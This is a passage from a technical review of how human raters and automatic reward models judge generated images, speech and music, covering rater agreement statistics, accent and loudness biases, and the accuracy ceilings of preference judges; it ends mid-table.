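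Three raters then compared 160 pairs of the faithful images without seeing the written ideas. They said which image better realized a useful, expressive and unclichéd visual plan, and could call a tie. All three gave the same answer for 73.8% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.690. At least two agreed on 98.8% of pairs, but raters answering at random in the same proportions would have done so on about 91%.

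Two features of the design probably raised agreement. With the faithfulness check, raters did not have to choose between a beautiful image and an accurate one. The six language models came from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking of written ideas, which meant many pairs were far apart in quality. When the majority chose a winner, it was the higher-ranked model in 142 of 147 cases. Agreement would probably have been lower if the six models had been equally good, as it was among the four similar generators in HPD v2.

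### Judging only faithfulness

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, asked raters a much narrower question. Each pair contains a faithful image of an unusual subject and an unfaithful image of a typical one. For a prompt describing an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it, the faithful image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Other pairs show objects, such as a bean bag and a chair, or people who fit or defy social stereotypes.

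The researchers used two vision-language models to discard images that did not match their descriptions. They also scored the faithful and unfaithful images with software that measures visual quality. The averages were almost the same (76.34 and 76.21 on one measure), so neither group was generally sharper or cleaner.

Six raters, all researchers or graduates, judged 900 pairs divided equally among animals, people and objects. They were told to check the subjects, numbers, colours and positions that the prompt mentioned, and to ignore how common, realistic or beautiful an image was. They could also call a tie.

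Roy and colleagues report a mean weighted kappa of 0.681, with individual pairs of raters ranging from 0.405 to 0.874. The mean was 0.705 for animals, 0.691 for objects and 0.648 for people. The three pairs with values below 0.6 all included the same rater, and without that person the average over the remaining pairs would be 0.76. The low values therefore reflect one unusual rater more than a general difficulty with the task, though only repeated judgments could show whether this person was careless or consistently read the prompts differently.

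The majority of raters chose the faithful image in 91% of animal pairs, 86% of pairs with people and 82% of object pairs. They may have been right in some of the other pairs too, because some of the "faithful" images may have had faults. A trained person who checked a sample of the image filter's decisions about which images to keep disagreed with 14% of them.

Automatic scorers did much worse on the same 900 pairs. The table shows how often each gave the faithful image the higher score.

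| Scorer | How it works | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters | | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | Similarity of text and image | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| AlignScore | Similarity of text and image | 51% | 34% | 32% |
| BLIPv2Score | Similarity of text and image | 33% | 39% | 43% |
| PickScore | Reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward | Reward model trained on the dataset of the same name | 52% | 48% | 62% |
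| HPS v2 | Reward model trained on HPD v2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| VQAScore | Model that answers questions about the image | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted to grade faithfulness | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Prompted to grade faithfulness | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| ProtoScore | Trained on 12,000 similar pairs | 95% | 91% | 98% |

PickScore and HPS v2 did worse than the 50% that random scores would give on a fine scale, so their errors were systematic. They usually gave the higher score to the typical but unfaithful image. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-4B could give only four grades, and the researchers counted ties as failures. Random grades would therefore have succeeded only 37.5% of the time, so GPT-5's results are better than a comparison with 50% suggests.

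PickScore and HPS v2 may have failed for reasons other than the votes used to train them. Both were built on CLIP, as was CLIPScore, which was not trained on preference votes and did about as badly. The votes also recorded which image people preferred, whereas Roy and colleagues tested faithfulness. If they had asked which image people preferred, many might have chosen the cat over the cockroach. Asking the same raters both which image they prefer and which is more faithful would show how much of the failure comes from predicting preference instead of faithfulness.

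Kappa can be misleading when one answer is nearly always right, as ProtoScore's results show. Its kappa with the raters' majority was about 0.2, which Roy and colleagues interpret as modest agreement. On the animal pairs, however, ProtoScore chose the faithful image 95% of the time and the majority did so 91% of the time. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would agree on 87% of pairs, so a kappa of 0.18 corresponds to actual agreement of about 89%.

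### Which figures can be compared

In two more studies, three raters judged each item. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), raters scored single images from 1 to 5. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), raters compared two sets of images while imagining that they needed a picture for a project presentation. The table leaves out Pick-a-Pic, for which Ma and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists no agreement figure. A dash means the column does not apply or the number is unclear.

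| Study | Raters per item | Ties | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (ImageReward) | — | Yes | Rank four to nine images by preference | 65.3% between two raters |
| Wu and colleagues (HPD v2) | 1 in training part, 10 in test part | No | Rank images, usually putting looks before faithfulness | 78.1% between two raters (test part) |
| *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* | 3 | — | Score one image from 1 to 5 | About 25% identical, 85% within one point |
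| *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* | 3 | — | Choose the better set for a presentation, on a graded scale | Kappa 0.33 to 0.58 |
| Ma and colleagues (HPDv3) | 9 to 19 | No | Choose by beauty, faithfulness and coherence | 76.5% "convergence" |
| Luo and colleagues (Ekphrasis) | 3 | Yes | Choose the more useful, expressive and unclichéd image | 73.8% unanimous, Fleiss' kappa 0.690 |
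| Roy and colleagues | 6 in the study | Yes | Choose the more faithful image and ignore beauty and realism | Mean weighted kappa 0.681 |

Ekphrasis's 73.8% is the share of pairs on which three raters were unanimous, which is much harder to reach than the two-rater agreement measured by HPD v2's 78.1%. Any two Ekphrasis raters agreed on about 82% of pairs, even though they had a third answer to choose from. Agreement also depends on how far apart scores can be and still count as agreeing. If raters gave the five grades to 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of images, three people scoring at random in these proportions would land within one point of each other 41% of the time, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds.

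The two highest kappas are nearly equal but may reflect different levels of raw agreement. In Ekphrasis, the two sides won about equally often, and a kappa of 0.690 corresponded to raw agreement of about 82%. In the study by Roy and colleagues, the faithful image usually won. If each rater chose it 86% of the time and ties were rare, a kappa of 0.681 would mean two raters agreed on about 92% of pairs. The narrower question in that study may therefore have produced more agreement than the kappas suggest, although the two studies also used different images and raters.

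Agreement can vary with the prompts even when the task stays the same. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, kappa was 0.57 and 0.58 for prompts from two collections of image captions, but 0.33 for prompts from a third. Ignoring how strongly raters preferred a set of images changed these figures to 0.56, 0.62 and 0.41. The researchers found that for some of the prompts on which the three raters did not agree at all, both sets were relevant, so raters had little basis for choosing between them.

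### Four ways to ask about faithfulness

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, isolated the effect of the question by varying it while keeping the images the same. They collected more than 100,000 judgments of images that four generators made from about 2,000 prompts. All four rating templates concerned faithfulness to the prompt. Raters gave an image an overall grade, marked which words of the prompt it depicted, answered yes/no questions about its contents, or chose between two images side by side, with "unsure" as an option.

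Half the prompts came from existing collections. The researchers wrote the other half with a language model to test particular skills, such as counting or rendering text. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over generators or pairs of generators, and the generators' ranking by average score on the existing prompts.

| Template | Alpha, existing prompts | Alpha, skill prompts | Best to worst, existing prompts |
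|---|---|---|---|
| Word marking | 0.76 | 0.69 | SDXL, SD 1.5, Muse, Imagen |
| Overall grade | 0.64 | 0.58 | SDXL, SD 1.5, Muse, Imagen |
| Yes/no questions | 0.66 | 0.73 | SDXL, Imagen, Muse, SD 1.5 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.49 | No average score |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four, came a close second with two scoring templates and clearly last with the third. But on the skill prompts, all three templates put Muse first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last. Wiles and colleagues warn against relying on averages when the differences are small. SDXL had the highest average on the existing prompts, but it and Muse performed about equally well according to a significance test. Wiles and colleagues also found that the templates tended to give conflicting results on prompts that were hard to judge. For example, a rater may not know what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like, and raters can reasonably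 disagree about what counts as "a futuristic sculpture".

The detailed templates seem to raise agreement by giving raters fewer things to weigh at once. If an image has the right dog but the wrong hat, a rater giving an overall grade must decide how serious the error is, while a rater answering questions only has to say whether the requested dog and hat are each there. The analyst then decides how much the hat matters, usually by giving every word or question equal weight, so the total score can move further from what a user would care about even as agreement rises.

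Wiles and colleagues conclude that side-by-side comparison is less reliable than the detailed templates with the same number of raters. This seems to contradict the study of Chinese paintings, where comparisons produced more agreement than scores. The way alpha works may partly explain this. Some prompts are too hard for almost every generator, and raters easily agree that the resulting images deserve low marks, which raises alpha for scores. In a side-by-side comparison, both images come from the same prompt, so these easy agreements disappear and raters are left with the harder question of which image is better. A lower alpha therefore doesn't show that comparisons are worse for deciding which of two generators is better.

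The choice of template still changes many individual results. The scoring templates predicted the winner of a side-by-side comparison only about 70% of the time. Random error explains some of the mismatches, but the labels for training a reward model on individual pairs would differ noticeably depending on the template.

### Beauty against faithfulness

In HPD v2, raters who put looks before faithfulness to the prompt were often following instructions. Wu and colleagues told them to rank an image first if it was more attractive and better made, or if the other was badly distorted, even when the other matched the prompt better. The prompt was to decide only when the two images looked about equally good. In the guide's example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns should rank above a blurred, malformed cat that is closer to the prompt.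 A vote for the elf-eared cat is therefore consistent with the guide and isn't evidence that the rater overlooked the error.

An automatic scorer that never sees the prompt can indicate how much raters' choices depend on an image's looks. The Aesthetic Score Predictor, trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated images, picked the winner in 76.8% of HPD v2's test pairs, nearly matching the 78.1% rate at which one rater predicts another. CLIP, which measures how well an image matches the prompt, picked the winner in 65.1%. In ImageReward, where the instructions were different, the two scorers were about equal, at 57.4% and 57.1%. Ma and colleagues report that CLIP did better on Pick-a-Pic, with 60.8% against 56.8%, and the aesthetic scorer did better on HPDv3, with 59.9% against 48.6%.

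These results suggest that raters' votes depend heavily on looks in some datasets but not in others. They do not show that raters ignored faithfulness in HPD v2, because its test images include some from several weak generators. Those images are often both ugly and unfaithful, so a scorer that detects ugliness will also reject many unfaithful images. For HPDv3, researchers used an aesthetic scorer to choose which real photographs to include, and this could help such a scorer predict votes involving those photographs.

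Putting looks first may also have helped the generator CogView2 in HPD v2. Wu and colleagues describe its images as attractive but hard to control with a prompt. HPD v2's raters agreed only 62.1% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which suggests that the two were close. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators, however, CogView2 came last with 74 wins, against 362 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This gap between the studies may have other causes, because they used different prompts and Xu and colleagues compared only the best of ten images from each generator.

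None of this identifies the features that raters responded to. An aesthetic score may depend on composition, subject or distorted limbs as well as strong colours and sharp edges. Wu and colleagues plotted the brightness and colour of each generator's images, but comparing these with how often each generator won would not identify the features either, because generators differ in many other ways. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select images over several rounds, the results were oversaturated, but this could reflect a flaw in the scorer rather than a preference in the votes.

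A direct test would change only one feature, for instance by raising an image's saturation by a fixed amount, and ask raters to choose between the two versions. Suppose 60% choose the stronger colours, a lead of 0.41 Bradley–Terry points, and 80% prefer a faithful image to an unfaithful one with the same colours, a lead of 1.39 points. If the two effects add up, the faithful image still wins 73% of the time when only the unfaithful one has stronger colours. But if two images would otherwise split the vote 52% to 48%, giving the slightly worse one stronger colours would raise its share to 58%. A mild preference for strong colours would therefore matter most in comparisons between good generators, where raters also agree least.

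One defense of such votes is that beauty is part of what users want from an image. Xu and colleagues list a mismatch with mainstream aesthetic taste among the problems of image generators, along with missing objects and malformed bodies. Someone making a poster may sensibly choose a striking picture with one wrong detail over a dull but correct one. That vote is a valid answer to "Which do you prefer?" and is misleading only if a developer treats it as a measure of how closely the image matches the prompt.

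This defence is weaker for features that gain their appeal from the comparison. A heavily saturated picture may make the one beside it look dull, yet be no more pleasing when seen alone. An experimenter could test this by showing each version to a separate group and comparing the scores. If the advantage of strong colours disappeared, it would have come from the side-by-side layout, and a generator trained on such votes would be getting better at winning side-by-side comparisons, which its users never see.

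## Generated speech: what listeners mean by natural

Current speech generators rarely get words wrong, so developers mostly compare them on how natural they sound. The usual measure is a mean opinion score (MOS) for naturalness, taken from listeners who hear one sentence at a time. These scores have become hard to use, partly because good systems now get nearly the same score and partly because listeners understand "natural" differently.

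### Scores near the top of the scale

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that MOS has too little resolution for current systems. A listener who has given one clip a 5, the highest score, cannot rate a better clip any higher. As systems improve, further gains therefore raise the average less, while listeners' habits and moods add as much noise as before.

*CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) had 25 listeners rate English clips from 24 speech systems, along with real recordings. Each system received about 780 ratings. The real recordings averaged 4.045 for naturalness and ranked ninth. Four of the eight systems above them led by less than 0.03 points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.06 on each score. Telling apart two systems that differ by 0.025 points would take nearly 10,000 independent ratings of each.

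When a system outscores real speech, listeners may be rewarding cleaner sound rather than a more human voice. Huang and colleagues point out that the real recordings contain noise, which some voice-cloning systems leave out when they copy a speaker.

A clip's score also depends on the other clips in the test, as ITU's experiment showed for pictures. This test included three heavily compressed versions that scored about 1.4, and without them listeners would probably have given mid-quality clips lower grades. Cooper and colleagues tell researchers to run rival systems in their own listening test instead of quoting published scores. They also note that pairwise comparisons and deliberately difficult sentences can reveal differences that an ordinary MOS test misses.

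### Four definitions of "natural"

Researchers give listeners different definitions of "natural". *VoiceStar* (2025) told listeners to judge how likely it was that a real human had made the recording, and to listen for metallic or mumbled speech. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) asked how human a clip sounded but told listeners to ignore emotion and prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Huang and colleagues told listeners to consider prosody. A flat but clean voice could therefore score well when listeners ignore prosody and badly when they consider it. Cooper and colleagues add that papers often report "naturalness" when the question they asked listeners was worded differently.

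Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, measured how much the definition matters. They took English sentences read by 20 Japanese learners and four Americans, and cleaned the recordings with software so that background noise would not reveal which speakers were learners. They then made three more versions of each recording with systems that take speech apart and rebuild it. The weakest of these was WORLD, an older signal-processing method. In total there were 480 clips, all with the timing and pronunciation of a real person.

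The researchers recruited 320 listeners online, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese. Each listener rated 48 clips under one of four instructions, so 40 people from each language group followed each instruction. Everyone also heard two clips with an artificially flat pitch, and the researchers kept only listeners who rated each of these clips 1 or 2.

The first four columns of the table below describe the recordings that the researchers cleaned but did not rebuild. The last column shows how far WORLD lowered the scores of the Japanese speakers.

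| Listeners and instruction | American speakers | Japanese speakers | Accent gap | Loss from WORLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: natural | 4.28 | 2.75 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| English: human-like | 3.95 | 2.89 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| English: natural as native speech | 3.96 | 2.51 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| English: natural as non-native speech | 3.96 | 2.91 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| Japanese: natural | 4.23 | 3.33 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
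| Japanese: human-like | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Japanese: natural as native speech | 4.18 | 2.78 | 1.40 | 0.08 |
| Japanese: natural as non-native speech | 3.54 | 3.10 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

Under the plain instruction, English-speaking listeners rated real people with Japanese accents 2.75 out of 5. The accent lowered the score by 1.53 points, while the old rebuilding method lowered it by only 0.31. If one speech generator produces a stronger accent than another, an ordinary naturalness test may mostly measure the accent.

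Onda and colleagues recommend asking how human-like a clip sounds. This worked well for Japanese listeners. The accent gap fell to 0.35 and the loss from WORLD rose to 0.59, so technical faults now counted for more than the accent. The evidence from English-speaking listeners is weaker. Their gap also shrank, but mostly because they gave the Americans lower scores. Their average score for the Japanese speakers across all four versions of the clips hardly changed (2.62 to 2.64), and they still rated real people below 3 for sounding human.

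Telling listeners to judge the clips as non-native speech narrowed the accent gap about as much, but Japanese listeners given this instruction could barely tell recordings processed with WORLD from those that were not. A small accent gap is therefore not enough to show that a question is good, because listeners also have to notice the faults.

The researchers also checked whether speakers with stronger accents scored lower. The correlation between a speaker's proficiency and naturalness score averaged 0.52 for both groups of listeners under the plain instruction. Under the human-like instruction, it fell to 0.43 for the English speakers and 0.33 for the Japanese speakers. With only 20 speakers rated, the true correlation behind a measured 0.52 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, so these differences are weaker evidence than the average scores.

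Listeners share this bias, so averaging more ratings, which helped in ParsVoice, would not remove it. The bias also affects automatic scorers such as UTMOS, a widely used predictor of MOS, which gave lower scores to real speakers with stronger accents. Onda and colleagues note that developers use UTMOS to select training data and as a reward in training, which could unintentionally push generators towards native accents.

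### Listeners who share the accent

Under the plain instruction, Japanese listeners rated the Japanese speakers 0.58 points higher than English-speaking listeners did. The two groups rated the American speakers almost the same, so the Japanese listeners were not just more generous overall. The Japanese listeners had probably heard more Japanese-accented English and could better tell an accent from a technical fault.

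Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect across ten English accents. Listeners who shared the speaker's accent gave an average of 3.62 for naturalness, and the rest gave 3.49. The difference was statistically significant over all clips but not for the real recordings alone, where the averages were 4.15 and 4.03. The researchers conclude that judgments of real speech are fairly robust to the listener's accent. They suggest that the difference across all clips arose because most systems were trained mainly on American English, which sounds more natural to American listeners.

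The evidence for this is weak. The difference was 0.12 points for real recordings and 0.13 for all clips, so the difference for real recordings may have missed significance only because there were far fewer ratings. Nineteen of the 25 listeners were American, so "same accent" mostly means Americans hearing Americans, and the comparison can't fully separate a preference for one's own accent from the quality of the American clips. The effect was larger when listeners judged whether two clips had the same accent (4.24 against 3.96).

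### Paragraphs, dialogues and scenes

All of these tests used single sentences, but a sentence can sound fine alone and still stress the wrong word for its place in a story. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark et al., 2019) compared ratings of isolated sentences, whole paragraphs, and sentences that followed some context. Ratings of the same material differed between the three settings and did not always correlate.

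*DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer speech with 1,038 scenes from films, podcasts and other sources. The scenes average 43 seconds and seven turns of dialogue. An automatic judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each generated scene with the real recording, and a score of 50 means the two did equally well. Qwen3-TTS generated each line separately, and the researchers then joined the lines. In Chinese, it scored 60.6 for the expressiveness of single lines but 28.2 for fluency over the whole scene. If the judge's scores match how people hear the scenes, this is the kind of difference that a test of single sentences would miss.

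Hu and colleagues checked that by having people judge some of the pairs. They awarded a full point when a person and the judge gave the same answer, half a point when only one of them called a tie, and nothing when they chose opposite sides. Agreement with individual listeners ranged from 65% to 73%, depending on the question. Random answers would score about 56% if people used the three options equally often, so this agreement is weaker than the percentages suggest. Agreement with the most common human answer was higher, up to 82% for how natural the interaction sounded, but that figure comes from 38 scenes. All these percentages measure agreement between listeners and the judge, and listeners may agree with each other more or less often.

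Asking listeners about a single aspect of long speech can make it easier to judge. *TurnNat* (2026) altered natural conversations and asked three listeners per pair which version had the more natural turn-taking. The listeners also rated audible artifacts separately. Editing a pause can leave a click, and without the separate rating, a listener who dislikes the click might seem to dislike the timing.

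### Agreement on dubbed speech

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechCritic*, asked for one overall verdict on speech of the kind used in dubbing. A listener heard an English utterance and two Japanese versions of it, then chose the better version, with no option to call a tie. Both versions had the same words, and listeners were told to ignore translation quality. Three native Japanese speakers who understood English judged most pairs, and the researchers ran a similar test in Spanish.

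Three raters form three pairs of raters. When all three choose the same clip, all three pairs agree. When they split two to one, only one pair does. The share of agreeing pairs is therefore

(unanimous + split / 3) / (unanimous + split)

This gives an agreement rate of (160 + 116/3) / 276 = 72.0% for English–Japanese and (136 + 156/3) / 292 = 64.4% for English–Spanish. Raters who guessed would agree half the time, so correcting for chance gives 0.44 and 0.29.

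These percentages are ordinary for preference votes. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists agreement of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for judgments of whether answers were helpful and harmless, and 60% for music. It says such figures are not directly comparable across studies.

Listeners had to name an overall winner even when two clips were nearly equal, which probably lowered agreement. When they compared the Japanese clips on five separate qualities, they could call a tie, and they often did. A majority heard no clear difference in audio artifacts in 88% of pairs, and none in pronunciation in 70%. Ties were in the minority only for emotion (25%) and timing (40%).

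Dubbing may also be hard to rate reliably. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), alpha was 0.68 to 0.85 for dubbed video and 0.89 to 1.00 for podcasts. Raters agreed more on broad questions, such as overall quality, than on fine audio details, such as naturalness.

### The ceiling on a speech judge's accuracy

Researchers usually measure a speech reward model by how often it picks the clip that most raters preferred. With only three raters, the majority sometimes prefers a different clip from the one a much larger panel would have chosen. Even a model that always picked the larger panel's choice would be marked wrong on those pairs.

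The share of three-rater majorities that the best possible model would match depends on how difficulty varies between pairs. If every English–Japanese pair were equally hard, 72% agreement between two raters would mean that each sided with the larger panel 83% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72). A majority of three would then do so 92% of the time, so a model could be expected to match at most 92% of the majorities. At the other extreme, if 44% of pairs had an obvious winner and raters flipped a coin on the other 56%, two raters would still agree on 72% of pairs (0.44 + 0.56/2), but no model could be expected to match more than 72% of the majorities.

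| | English–Japanese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 160 | 136 |
| Split pairs | 116 | 156 |
| Agreement between two raters | 72% | 64% |
| Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard | 92% | 86% |
| Ceiling if pairs are either obvious or coin flips | 72% | 64% |

Both extremes produce the same number of unanimous pairs, so three votes per pair are not enough to distinguish them. Results from the judge trained by Huo and colleagues look more like the second extreme, the coin-flip case. Their best version matched the majority vote on 73.9% of English–Japanese pairs overall, 85.9% of unanimous pairs and 56.9% of split ones. A perfect model would match about 88% of unanimous pairs and 50% of split ones in the coin-flip case. If all pairs were equally hard, a judge that did this well on unanimous pairs should have matched about 74% of the split ones.

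The judge may also miss subtle differences that listeners hear. Huo and colleagues collected 20 votes on each of 30 pairs, and data like this could show whether it does. If votes on many pairs were split almost evenly, the judge would have little left to learn from these labels, but consistent majorities of 16 or 17 would mean that it was missing something.

The researchers report that one rater matches the panel's majority 85.8% of the time, but they warn against treating this rate as a strict ceiling. Counting the rater's own vote in the majority inflates the figure. Three people guessing at random would each match their own majority 75% of the time.

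### SpeechJudge, REAL and VoiceJudge

*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected what is probably the largest public set of such votes. In two months, 69 trained raters compared 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips in Chinese, English or a mixture. Two raters judged each pair for naturalness, and a third joined if they disagreed. All the raters gave the same answer (first clip, second clip or tie) for 51.5% of pairs. Guessing would produce 33% if the three answers were equally common. Agreement was lower when the voice to be copied was expressive, for example emotional, whispering or accented.

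Zhang and colleagues limited their test set to 1,000 pairs in which every rater preferred the same clip. Their reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, picked the preferred clip in 77.2% of pairs. A plain Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data reached 72.7%, and the best general-purpose model they tested reached 69.1%. These figures are not comparable with the 73.9% from *SpeechCritic*, because that test included pairs on which raters disagreed.

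Keeping only the pairs on which two raters agree raises the highest score a model can expect, but not to 100%, because raters can agree by chance. If half of all pairs had an obvious winner and raters chose at random on the rest, a third of the agreements would be due to chance and a perfect model would score 83%.

Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, reached 84.4% on 400 Chinese pairs from this test, so the test's true ceiling is probably at least that high. Their model ties each preference to particular stretches of audio. To make the training data, the researchers used two speech models to describe the differences between the clips in each pair and a third program to supply the time of each word. A coordinating model had the first two reanalyze the audio wherever their descriptions conflicted. The finished report might link a misplaced pause to the rhythm of the sentence, and the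 rhythm to the final choice. The researchers then discarded every report whose choice differed from the human vote, which left 11,947 for training.

The human votes are therefore a check on the verdict but not on the marked spans. A report's verdict can be right even if it rests on a pause that bothered nobody. In *RedPen* (2022), three people marked the unnatural stretches of each clip, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.697 when the clips were divided into short bins. Marking by hand is slow, but it would show whether the spans in REAL are the ones listeners object to.

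Song and colleagues also built a harder test using speech from four strong generators. Ten raters judged each pair, and the researchers kept the 207 pairs on which at least seven agreed. The model's accuracy fell to 65.4%. Disagreement between raters does not explain this result, because a randomly chosen rater would side with the majority on these pairs at least 70% of the time. The model scored slightly below that minimum, although the margin of error with 207 pairs is more than six points.

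The model's errors on single pairs also distorted its comparison of generators. It ranked all four in the same order as the raters did, but it underestimated one generator's win rate by 14.6 percentage points and overestimated another's by 13.4. Random errors shrink leads in this way, so a developer could use such a model to pick the best of several systems but not to measure its lead.

In *M5-TTS*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used VoiceJudge, a reward model they had trained on about 100,000 human votes, to compare their small speech generator with a rival. VoiceJudge selected their generator's clip in 84.9% of 311 pairs, and in 86.5% when they swapped the order of the clips. The swap changed its selection in 23 pairs (7.4%). In 14 of these it selected whichever clip came first both times, and in nine whichever came second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

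A model that changes its answer when the order of a pair is reversed must be wrong in one of the two orders. Its average accuracy over both orders therefore cannot exceed 96.3%, though disagreement between raters sets a much lower limit. A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Li and colleagues describe VoiceJudge's agreement with people as good but give no figure for it alongside these results.

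### Loudness

Loudness is the easiest surface feature of speech to change by accident, because generators differ in their output level. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) measured its effect by pairing a synthetic clip with a copy that was 6 decibels louder, which doubles the sound wave's amplitude. Listeners preferred the louder copy 61% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Five automatic speech judges, including SpeechJudge, preferred it 58% of the time on average.

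Between two otherwise equal systems, a 61% win rate is a lead of 0.46 Bradley–Terry points. A system that would win 45% of comparisons at equal volume would win 56% if it played 6 decibels louder. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 90 votes, from fifteen listeners judging 12 such pairs. The original clips were also fairly quiet, so some listeners may have preferred the louder copy because they could hear it better. A test at a comfortable volume might find a smaller effect.

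The judges and the listeners differed more on the other features the same study varied. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first-named clip won, again counting ties as half a win.

| Comparison | Listeners | Automatic judges |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder, against the original | 61% | 58% |
| Wordier sentence, against a shorter one with the same meaning | 55% | 71% |
| Happy delivery, against neutral | 41% | 53% |
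| Sad delivery, against neutral | 22% | 40% |

The preference for wordy sentences comes mostly from the judge models, since listeners chose them 55% of the time, which could be chance. People and judge models both seem to prefer louder clips, so checking a reward model against human votes will not expose that preference. The explanations that some judge models write do not help either. UniSRM, for example, preferred louder clips but never used words such as "loud" or "quiet" in its explanations.

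The emotional clips were recordings of real speakers, yet listeners preferred the neutral version of a sentence to the sad version of the same sentence by a wide margin. As with the Japanese accents, people marked down human speech. A speech generator trained on such votes could learn to read sad lines in a neutral voice.

Volume, unlike accent or emotion, is easy to equalize between clips. Huo and colleagues advise researchers to set all clips to the same loudness and trim the silence at both ends before the test. Cooper and colleagues recommend a tool based on an ITU standard that measures the level of active speech, so that long pauses don't cause the software to turn up the surrounding words. Letting listeners set the volume themselves, as *VoiceStar* did, makes the test more comfortable but doesn't change the difference in loudness between the two clips.

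Matching the volume in a new test does not fix a reward model trained on unmatched clips. Its developer can check whether the model favors louder clips by having it score a few hundred clips against louder copies of the same clips. This requires no new votes from listeners, because consistently higher scores for the louder copies are an error.

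## Generated music: fidelity, musicality and taste

Listeners can judge generated speech against how people talk, but they have no such standard for music. Low agreement about music may therefore come from differences in taste instead of careless listening, and the cause can't be determined from most published votes.

### Two questions about each pair

*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) introduces MusicPrefs, a set of 2,520 pairs of instrumental clips from seven openly available generators, with 120 pairs for each combination of two generators. Both clips in a pair came from the same prompt, but raters didn't see it, so they couldn't reward a clip for how well it followed the prompt.

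Raters answered two questions about each pair. For fidelity, they said which recording sounded clearer, on a range from a walkie-talkie to a studio-quality sound system. For musicality, they said which was more "conventionally musical", meaning closer to a well-composed song than to something abstract, noisy or chaotic. They called a tie in 25% of fidelity judgments and 19% of musicality judgments.

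The answer to the musicality question depends less on taste than the answer to "Which do you prefer?" would, because even someone who loves experimental noise can tell which clip is more conventional. But a generator trained on these votes would learn to produce conventional music, whether or not its users want it.

Raters' answers on fidelity and musicality matched in 61% of pairs. If the answers had been unrelated, with votes for a clip split evenly between the two clips, they would have matched in 35% (0.25 × 0.19 + 2 × 0.375 × 0.405). Raters therefore treated fidelity and musicality as related but different. The two may be related because some generators are better at both, or because a clean recording makes the music seem better.

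### What a majority of three is worth

The researchers had two more raters judge 126 of the pairs to check agreement. They report that raters reached a majority in 76% of fidelity judgments and 88% of musicality judgments.

One reading is that a tie can be the majority answer. If three raters voted independently, choosing ties at the observed rates and otherwise picking at random, at least two would agree in 79% of fidelity judgments and 81% of musicality judgments. On this reading, the actual raters agreed about fidelity slightly less often than expected by chance.

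However, Huang and colleagues define a majority differently. They discard all ties, drop any pair with fewer than two votes left, and count how many of the remaining pairs have two votes for the same clip. Three remaining votes always produce a majority, while two produce one only if they agree. With a tie rate of t and s = 1 − t, guessing raters would reach a majority in this share of the pairs:

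(s + 1.5t) / (s + 3t)

| | Fidelity | Musicality |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from guessing, if a tie can win | 79% | 81% |
| Expected from guessing, under the paper's definition | 75% | 79% |
| Reported | 76% | 88% |
| Implied agreement between two raters who each chose a clip | 52% | 71% |

Raters agreed on musicality more often than if they had guessed, but their agreement on fidelity is barely distinguishable from guessing. The last row gives the rate of agreement that would produce the reported majorities, in place of the 50% expected from guessing. These rates could be off by about 15 percentage points, because a pair can lack a majority only if exactly one of its three raters called a tie, and there were probably about 50 such pairs for each question. Those pairs are also likely to be more evenly matched than average, so raters may well have agreed more often on the rest.

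Raters agreed less about sound quality than about music. One possible reason is that they listened on their own devices, and hiss that is obvious on good headphones may be inaudible on a laptop.

The other 2,394 pairs have only one rater each. If all pairs were equally hard, 71% agreement on musicality would mean that a single vote matched the choice of a much larger panel 82% of the time. For fidelity, 52% agreement would mean a match only 60% of the time, so a single fidelity vote is weak evidence about which clip in such a pair sounds better.

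### Why the ranking can still be useful

Each generator appeared in 720 pairs, which leaves about 540 fidelity votes once ties are excluded. If careful listeners would prefer a generator to its rivals 80% of the time, but 40% of votes were flipped at random, the generator would still win 56% of its votes. The margin of error with 540 votes is about four points. Against any single rival there are only about 90 votes and the margin is about ten points, so the order of generators ranked next to each other remains doubtful.

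Huang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of votes. The scores in each column of the table add up to about 100. A generator's expected win rate against another is its score divided by the sum of their two scores.

| Generator | Fidelity | Musicality | Both pooled |
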